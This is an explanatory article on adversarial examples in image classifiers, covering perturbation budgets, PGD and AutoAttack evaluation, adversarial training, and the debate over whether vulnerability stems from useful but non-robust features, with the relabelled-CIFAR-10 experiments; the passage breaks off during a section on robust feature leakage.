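# Non-robust features and adversarial vulnerability: why training for accuracy can leave models exposed

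## What are adversarial examples, and how are they made and measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern to each. AlexNet then labelled several of them "ostrich". The researchers could cause errors this way for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

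The result was puzzling because these networks did very well on ordinary images. It also mattered for security, since similar networks were going into self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. More than a decade later, nobody has a complete defence, and researchers still disagree about the cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave an influential explanation, which is that the networks rely on patterns that do predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. To judge that explanation, a reader needs to know what models are ordinarily trained to do, how an attacker searches for a damaging change, and how researchers measure the result.

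### Classifiers, loss and clean accuracy

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, horses, airplanes and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple operations with adjustable weights and produces a score for each of the ten classes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

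A loss function puts a number on how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. Standard training is the search for weights θ that make the average loss over the N training images as small as possible. In the notation of Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, slightly simplified, that is

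$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

where x is an image, y its correct label and L the loss. The search runs by gradient descent. For a small batch of images, the computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch. The formula contains no term for which patterns the network should use, and none for images that lie close to the training images without being among them.

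Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images held out from training that a model classifies correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a clean accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR-10 for a model with standard training.

### Perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

Researchers start with an image x that the classifier correctly labels y and add a perturbation δ, a list of 3,072 positive or negative changes. The result x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than y, the size of δ is at most ε, and x + δ is still a valid image. The number ε, called the perturbation budget, sets the largest change that counts as small. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ.

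The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value in the image. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in this norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows each value to move by up to eight levels. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, a difference in shade that is hard to spot. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each independently.

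The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A typical limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker could change a single colour value by half its range, or change every value by about 0.009, a little over two levels out of 255.

Both norms only roughly approximate how noticeable a change is to people. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that under ℓ∞, changing one corner pixel has the same size as changing every pixel by the same amount. Researchers use these norms mainly because they are easy to compute with.

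The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the model still classified 51% of them correctly. Random noise almost never points in the few directions that cause errors, so an attacker has to search for them.

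Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. For models with standard training, it is usually zero. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm, and their standard network's accuracy fell from 95.25% on clean images to 4.49% at a budget of 0.25 and 0% at 0.5.

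### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who has a copy of a network can use gradients to change an image so that the network's loss rises, keeping the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step with the fast gradient sign method. They computed whether raising each colour value would increase or decrease the loss, then moved every value by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increased the loss. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, a step about the size of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record changed the label of a photograph.

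Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

For the ℓ∞ budget it works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each of the 3,072 values.
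3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every value by the step size α in that direction.
4. Apply the projection Π: if a value has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

Mądry and colleagues used steps of two levels with a budget of eight. If a pixel's original red value is 120, the random start might move it to 123. If the gradient then points towards a higher value at every step, the next two steps take it to 125 and 127. A third step would take it to 129, so the projection brings it back to 128, the most the budget allows. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ whenever its total length exceeds ε.

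The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD can reach different ones from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks that were all nearly the same height. They took this as evidence that a network able to withstand PGD would also withstand any other attack that relies only on gradients. Their evidence could not rule out a rare, much higher peak.

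### Why reliable scores need several attacks

Nobody can check every altered version of an image within the perturbation budget, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images on which it fails. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might have succeeded on more images, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces failures of PGD to its fixed step size, which suits some models and not others, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on one class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one CIFAR-10 model, nearly every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero. Dividing the model's scores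 by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, was enough to make PGD effective again.

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that automatically shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's output scores. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the output scores, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

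Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it has become the usual way to compare defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, covered more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each defence's AutoAttack score beside the best known accuracy figure. Older robust accuracies measured with PGD alone call for more caution.

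### Adversarial training

The main defence to have held up under such tests is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training objective. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most for given weights. The trainer solves the outer part by finding weights that minimize the average of these worst losses. If that average were close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the model on typical images.

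Each step of adversarial training starts with a batch of labeled images. The computer holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each image, for seven rounds in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using the original correct labels. Because this changes the network slightly, the computer generates new perturbations for the next batch using the updated weights. Seven rounds of PGD add seven gradient computations to every weight update, so the method takes several times as much computation as standard training.

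Adversarial training can fail badly when the inner attack uses less compute. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at a large budget, the network learned to resist that method's perturbations but not PGD. When they trained with PGD instead, their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, about eight points below that of standard training. Croce and Hein later measured 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 model from the same group, three points below the figure reported for that model, so most of its reported robustness held up, unlike that of many other defences. Newer models score considerably higher.

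### Explanations from before 2019

Before 2019, most researchers regarded adversarial examples as defects of the model. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that the prevailing view treated them as "aberrations" caused by the high dimension of the input or by statistical accidents in the training data. On that view, robustness and accuracy are separate goals, and a good enough repair would make an accurate model robust without reducing its accuracy. The four main explanations from that time are now historical, but no replacement is generally accepted. Salvatore and colleagues reviewed the theories in March 2026 and found no consensus.

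Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction therefore changes the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With thousands of inputs, many invisible changes add up to a large one. Tanay and Griffin objected that the total also grows with n, and found that enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels did not make the problem worse. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later showed that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of a network, so the network is usually not linear even over that short distance.

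Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial examples to boundary tilting, a form of overfitting. Natural images fill a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and a class boundary can separate the classes correctly on the sheet but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet everywhere. Stronger regularisation, meaning a penalty on complicated solutions, should straighten the boundary. Boundary tilting doesn't explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had already found transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which is hard to attribute to the quirks of one training set.

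A third group sought an explanation in high-dimensional geometry. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied models that distinguish points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions. They proved that if a model misclassifies a small constant fraction of points, a typical point is within a distance of order 1/√n of an error. However, real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the argument probably cannot account for practical adversarial examples by itself. The argument also does not explain why adversarial training works as well as it does on real photographs.

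The last explanation was a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple problem with d input dimensions in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one requires a number of examples that grows with √d. This is consistent with robust training being harder, but it doesn't explain what the accurate classifier learns from so little data, or why what it learns works on new images but fails under a small perturbation.

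## Why would training for accuracy favour features that break easily?

A classifier that is accurate on new images must have learned real patterns in them. Ilyas and colleagues traced such classifiers' failures under attack to some of the same patterns that make them accurate.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) came close to this idea a year earlier in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. They looked for fixed patterns that raise or lower a network's score for one class when added to almost any picture. Adding mild diamond-shaped stripes, for instance, changed a network's label from "deer" to "frog". They found that the patterns the networks used to tell classes apart were also the ones that fooled them most easily.

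### The argument step by step

Ilyas and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. Standard training rewards accuracy and nothing else, so a classifier will use any pattern that helps to predict the label. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but a network has no reason to prefer these to an equally predictive pattern that nobody can see.
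2. Ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse.
3. Networks with standard training rely on such patterns.
4. An attacker who reverses them therefore changes the prediction, while everything a person would look at stays the same.

The training objective is enough to show that standard training does not take brittleness into account. But experiments are needed to show whether photographs contain predictive but brittle patterns and whether networks rely on them, and the argument depends on the results.

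If this explanation is right, it accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on similar data learn similar brittle patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network also reverses it for others. Vulnerability would also be partly a matter of human preference, because people set the perturbation budget by what they regard as a small change, and a predictive pattern need not survive such a change. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that training robust models will require building in human priors, meaning knowledge about which features people expect a model to use.

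In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered critics of their earlier paper, in which they had claimed less than its title suggests. They distinguished two ways in which a network can be fragile. It may put a large weight on something that has no bearing on the classes in real photographs, which is a bug that could be removed without losing accuracy. Or it may depend on a pattern that helps to classify real photographs but that an attacker can flip. The group accepted that bugs exist and can cause adversarial examples, but argued that fixing every bug would still leave a network exposed if it relied on useful but brittle patterns.

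### The definitions

The formal version has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks or a weighted sum of pixel values whose weights look like static. To make features comparable, Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale each one to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution D.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

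$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho$$

The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label. If the two classes are equally common, the average of this product is the correlation between feature and label. A feature with a negative correlation is just as useful, because a classifier can use −f instead.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

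$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to the image x, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. The attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. The left-hand side is the feature's robust usefulness.

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Its average under attack is negative, so it points towards the wrong class. For problems with many classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses an informal equivalent, in which the perturbed feature correlates with an incorrect class.

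A feature that is robust at one perturbation budget ε may not be at a larger one. Usefulness is averaged over images, so a useful feature can still mislead on particular ones. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that happen to indicate the wrong class.

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) gave an earlier definition that doesn't use labels. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, they called a function robust if it varies across the dataset but hardly changes under perturbation. This definition is enough for finding stable functions, but it cannot express the idea that an unstable function might be worth using, which the argument of Ilyas and colleagues depends on.

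### What the loss leaves out

In this framework a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss that falls as the total agrees better with the label is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]\;=\;-\sum_f w_f\;\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]$$

where the right-hand side holds if the two classes are equally common. The only fact about a feature that enters this expression is its usefulness. Two features with a usefulness of 0.3 are interchangeable, even if one survives every allowed perturbation and the other reverses under all but the smallest. If the trainer caps the sum of the squared weights, the loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to the feature's usefulness. Every useful feature then gets some weight, however brittle it is.

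Cross-entropy is more complicated, because a feature's usefulness then depends on what it adds to the other features. But it too is calculated only from feature values on unmodified images. Adversarial training also uses the value of f at x + δ, so it can distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

### A worked example

Training for accuracy takes no account of how easily a feature breaks, which matters mainly when brittle features improve accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which the brittle features together predict the label better than the one robust feature does.

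Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number in the input, the strong feature, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The next 10,000 numbers are weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

A single weak feature is nearly useless for prediction, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

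The most accurate rule adds up the log-odds from every feature, where log-odds are the logarithm of how many times more probable one label is than the other. The strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, towards whichever label it indicates. A weak feature with value x contributes 2 × 0.03 × x, the logarithm of the ratio of its normal densities under the two labels. Over 10,000 weak features, these contributions add up to 18 on average in favour of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 6. The strong feature can change the answer only when the weak total falls between −2.9 and 2.9, which happens in about 0.6% of cases. The combined rule is right 99.95% of the time, less than a tenth of a percentage point more often than the weak features alone.

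An attacker may now change every number by up to 0.06, an ℓ∞ budget. This is small compared with the noise in each weak feature, which has a standard deviation of 1. The attacker moves each weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which changes its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then look as they would if the label were the opposite one. On average they contribute 18 units of log-odds towards the wrong answer, and the combined rule's accuracy falls below 1%. The attacker can only shrink the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, so its sign stays the same.

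| Feature | Clean accuracy | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.06 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% |
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 0.03 | −0.03 | 48.8% |
| Average of 10,000 weak features, rescaled to variance 1 | 99.87% | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.13% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that standard training finds the brittle rule in such problems when the classifier is a linear support vector machine. Their theorem requires weak features slightly stronger than these, with means of at least 0.04 when there are 10,000 of them, and a strong feature that is right at most 97.5% of the time. Standard training then gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while training on worst-case inputs gives all the weak features a weight of zero. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so a shortage of examples cannot be the cause.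 *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) extends the result on standard training to weak features that need not follow a normal distribution. There, a feature is non-robust if its mean for each class is within ε of zero.

Something like this artificial example happens with real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the digit, whereas adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. The standard classifier got 92.1% of clean test images right but only 15.0% under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, while the adversarially trained classifier got 74.7% right under attack. When they applied standard training to only a small set of the best-correlated pixels,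 the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they acknowledged, some of the weight on weakly correlated pixels may reflect chance patterns in a limited training set, so this experiment separates useful brittle features from noise less cleanly than the artificial example does.

### When a robust rule is available too

In the constructed problem, no rule is both highly accurate and robust, so a model trained to high accuracy will be brittle. Two theoretical results suggest that gradient descent favours brittle rules even where an accurate, robust rule exists. This goes further than the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that the loss does not distinguish brittle features from robust ones.

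Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied data that form well-separated clusters in d dimensions, with each cluster belonging to one of two classes. They showed that a small network can classify the data correctly while resisting perturbations up to a size proportional to √d, which is comparable to the distance between clusters. Gradient descent with very small steps instead leads to a network that also generalises well but that much smaller perturbations can fool. A single perturbation works on most inputs and on any network trained this way, so adversarial examples transfer between networks in this setting too.

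In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) worked out what the network learns from data with k clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another. A robust network would have a separate unit for each cluster, but gradient descent makes every unit respond to an average of the cluster centres.

A rough calculation, leaving out noise and constant terms, shows why averaging makes a feature brittle. Suppose each class has m clusters and every centre has length √d. A unit that averages the m centres of one class gives an output of d/m at any of them. The average has length √(d/m), so moving the input a distance t against it lowers the output by t√(d/m), and an attacker needs to move only √(d/m) to bring the output to zero. With 10,000 dimensions and 50 clusters per class, that distance is about 14, while neighbouring centres are about 141 apart. The averaged feature is accurate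 because it responds to every cluster of its class, but the same small move against the average cancels its response to all of them.

Li and colleagues also proved that the network becomes as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor, if the trainer labels each example with its cluster and not just its class. These finer labels supply human knowledge about which features matter. Both results concern two-layer networks and synthetic clusters, so they show that such a bias is possible, but not how much of the vulnerability of large image classifiers it explains.

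### Linear features and their robustness

The definitions become easy to work with when a feature is linear, that is, a weighted sum of the input values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula for this case. Let a be the list of weights and suppose that the inputs have mean zero. The feature is

$$f(x)=\frac{a^{\top}x}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

where ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx over the data, so that f has variance 1. Adding a perturbation δ changes f by aᵀδ/‖a‖_Σ, whatever the image. The attacker wants y times this change to be as low as possible. Any allowed δ can be replaced with −δ, so the sign of y makes no difference, and the lowest possible value of aᵀδ is −ε‖a‖_*. The symbol ‖·‖_* denotes the dual norm. For an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the absolute weights, and for an ℓ2 budget it is the ordinary length of a. Hence

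$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

A feature's robust usefulness is its correlation with the label minus ε times a ratio. The ratio is how far an attacker can push the feature divided by how much the feature varies naturally.

For a single weak feature in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the ratio is about 1, so robust usefulness is 0.03 − 0.06, or −0.03. For the average of all 10,000 features, the absolute weights sum to 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.032, so the ratio is about 32. Usefulness rises to 0.95, but the attacker's term rises to 1.90, so robust usefulness falls to −0.95. Averaging makes the feature accurate by cancelling independent noise, but the attacker's changes remain because they all push in the same direction.

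The formula also suggests that models trained on real data are likely to be vulnerable along directions in which images vary little compared with the attack budget. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two classes with normally distributed inputs. For a given total variance, the damage an ℓ2 attacker can do is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

Goh applied the formula to images of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. The features were directions of variation in the images that are independent of one another, from the most variable to the least. Fine-grained patterns were less robust than coarse ones, but also less useful. No single direction was both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined directions to build features that were.

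In one construction, which follows Tsipras and colleagues, Goh took all the directions below a chosen level of robustness, gave each the sign that made it correlate positively with the label, and added them up. Each direction was almost useless alone, but the sum was useful and still brittle. Goh considered this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other construction mixes just two directions, one robust and useful, the other brittle and useless. The mixture also meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, so the definition has a flaw.

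### Is the definition good enough?

A small example shows what is wrong with the mixture. Take the strong feature from before, with a usefulness of 0.90, and an input value u that has nothing to do with the label and hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Rescaled to variance 1, u moves by 6 when an attacker shifts it by 0.06. Add the two and rescale the sum. Its usefulness is 0.64 and its robust usefulness is −3.65. (The figure can fall below −1 because the rescaling uses unmodified inputs.)

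This sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but its usefulness comes entirely from the strong feature, while irrelevant noise makes it brittle. A network that relied on the sum would have an ordinary bug, and dropping u would make it both more accurate and more robust. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish the new explanation from the older one it was meant to replace.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition "vacuous". Under this definition, every data distribution has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a particular distribution by finding some. Every robust feature also has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. One could build this counterpart by keeping the feature's value on every image the distribution can produce and giving it the wrong sign on nearby images that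 never occur. Whether a dataset "has" non-robust features then depends on which functions one counts as features. Nakkiran also presented experiments on adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature.

In their paper, Ilyas and colleagues conceded the point about mixtures but argued that their experiments show more than their definition can express. In one experiment, they perturbed each training image towards a wrong class, chosen by a fixed rule, and relabelled it as that class. If the original network had relied only on mixtures, the perturbation would have flipped the useless, brittle part and left the robust part pointing to the original class. New networks trained on these images would then have learned to connect robust features with the wrong labels and failed on ordinary test images. They did not fail, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes.

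This is a good answer to Goh if the experiment holds up, because mixtures alone cannot produce the result and the argument needs only that some brittle features be useful in their own right. It does not repair the definition, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that a better one was a task for future research. Their reply to Nakkiran addresses his experiments but not his charge of vacuity. That charge seems correct of the formal definition, because "this dataset contains useful, non-robust features" is true of every dataset and so explains nothing. The substantive claim is that ordinary networks learn predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, and that other networks can learn the classes from those reversals.

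Later researchers have tried to restrict what counts as a feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the outputs of a network's next-to-last layer. This definition excludes invented twins, since the network has to compute the feature, but it makes features a property of one model.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, took their features from a mathematical description of how extremely wide networks learn, which splits a network's prediction into a fixed set of components. They measured usefulness by accuracy instead of correlation. That change would not exclude Goh's mixture by itself, but with a fixed set of components, features cannot be mixed at will. They found that some components classify well but lose nearly all their accuracy under attack. According to Tsilivis and Kempe, earlier work,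 apart from Goh's linear examples, had either assumed that networks depend on such features or shown it only indirectly.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, kept the original formulas but counted only features that correlate statistically with the data. Since nobody can list those features, they trained several copies of a network from different random starting points and tested whether a perturbation made for one also changed the predictions of the others. If it did, they took the perturbation to have altered a feature of the data, and if it hardly affected the other copies, they classed it as an adversarial bug, a quirk of the one network under attack. The test assumes that separately trained copies learn much the same features, which Crawford and colleagues expect to be false for some architectures and datasets.

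## What experiments show that non-robust features exist in real images?

Ilyas and colleagues looked for non-robust features indirectly, by changing the training images, because nobody can list every pattern a large network uses and test each one for brittleness. They made new versions of CIFAR-10 in which, as nearly as possible, only one kind of feature (robust or non-robust) predicts the label. They then trained a new network on each version in the standard way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images. High accuracy would mean that the features left in the dataset are enough to learn the classes.

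Researchers built the datasets in two ways. They either added an adversarial perturbation to every photograph and changed its label to match, or rebuilt every image so that a chosen network's internal response to it matched the response to the original.

### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

The first procedure runs as follows.

1. Give a ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers, standard training on CIFAR-10.
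2. Take a training image x with correct label y and choose a target class t.
3. Run PGD for 100 steps to make the network classify the image as t, keeping the total change within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This version of PGD lowers the loss for t, where the usual version raises the loss for y.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t and discard the correct label.
5. Repeat for every training image, then give a new network standard training on the stored images and labels.
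6. Test the new network on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

In symbols, with C for the first network, the stored image is

$$x_{adv}=\underset{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ L_C(x',t)$$

The dataset has two versions. In the random-label version, t is a random draw from all ten classes. In the fixed-shift version, t is the class after the image's original class in CIFAR-10's list, so every cat gets the label "deer" and every truck, the last class, gets "airplane".

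Both versions look badly mislabelled to a person, because the perturbations are almost invisible. Someone who learned the classes from the fixed-shift version would call every cat a deer and get every test image wrong. The networks did much better than that:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
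| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed-shift labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The experiments on it allowed perturbations of up to 3 in the ℓ2 norm. Its accuracy figures are harder to interpret than those for CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories behind the nine classes. If the test photographs cover those categories evenly, a classifier that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%.

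The CIFAR-10 results have held up. Ilyas and colleagues had searched over training settings, so they checked that they had not tuned their networks to one test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of test images collected by other researchers, the random-label network scored 55% and the fixed-shift network 44%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment for their 2026 paper and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed shift. Their fixed-shift result is ten points below the original but still more than three times chance.

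It is less clear how much the results depend on the size of the perturbation. A conference reviewer of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues raised this question, and the published results use only one perturbation budget for each dataset.

### Why the fixed shift is the stronger test

The random-label network scored higher, but the fixed-shift result is better evidence for non-robust features. A calculation with two classes shows why.

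Let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and let f be a feature whose usefulness, the average of y·f(x), is u. Suppose the attacker can move f by at most r within the budget and pushes it that far towards the new label t. The new network learns which way f points from the average of t·f over the perturbed images:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,t\cdot f(x_{adv})\,]=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } t \text{ is random}\\ r-u & \text{if } t=-y\end{cases}$$

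When the label t is chosen at random, the image's original content is unrelated to t and averages out. The effect of the attack remains because it always pushes the image toward t. The new network can therefore learn from any feature the attack changes, even a very robust one that changes only slightly.

With two classes, the fixed shift swaps the labels, so the original content of each image counts against its new label. The push has to outweigh that content, which it does only if r is greater than u. In that case the attacker can reverse the feature, so the feature is non-robust. An actual attack spreads its budget over many features and pushes each one less, but a smaller push cannot reverse a robust feature either.

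Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a robust feature f that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can move by 0.1. Under random labels, the average of t·f, the assigned label times the feature, becomes 0.1, so a network could learn to tell cats from dogs using the feature. Under swapped labels, the average is −0.9, so a network that used the feature would mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats.

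The fixed shift also lets researchers measure which kind of feature a network relies on more. Ilyas and colleagues tested the fixed-shift network a second time, counting an answer as right if it matched the shifted label, so "deer" was right for an image of a cat. They also built a control dataset, using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations.

| Network used to compute the perturbations | Random labels: accuracy on correct labels | Fixed shift: accuracy on correct labels | Fixed shift: accuracy on shifted labels |
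|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The network trained on the standard model's perturbations gave the correct label almost three times as often as the shifted label. Everything visible in its training images supported the shifted label, so it must have relied mostly on the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues took this as evidence that the brittle patterns are strong signals, since if they were faint, the network would have learned from the visible animals instead.

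The control used perturbations made with an adversarially trained network and gave the opposite result. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's prediction, so they add no strong brittle pattern associated with t. The new network learned from the visible animals and called cats deer. The effect therefore requires perturbations made with a network that uses brittle features, not just any small change to each image.

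### Robust feature leakage

Given the calculation above, some of the 63.3% accuracy may come from robust features that the attack changed slightly. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much. This required features that were certain to be robust, so Goh used linear features, for which a formula gives the effect of the worst perturbation.

Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as features. Each score stayed useful for its class under any ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.25. For at least 80% of test images, no perturbation of that size could change the classifier's prediction. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled datasets, giving it only these ten scores for each image.

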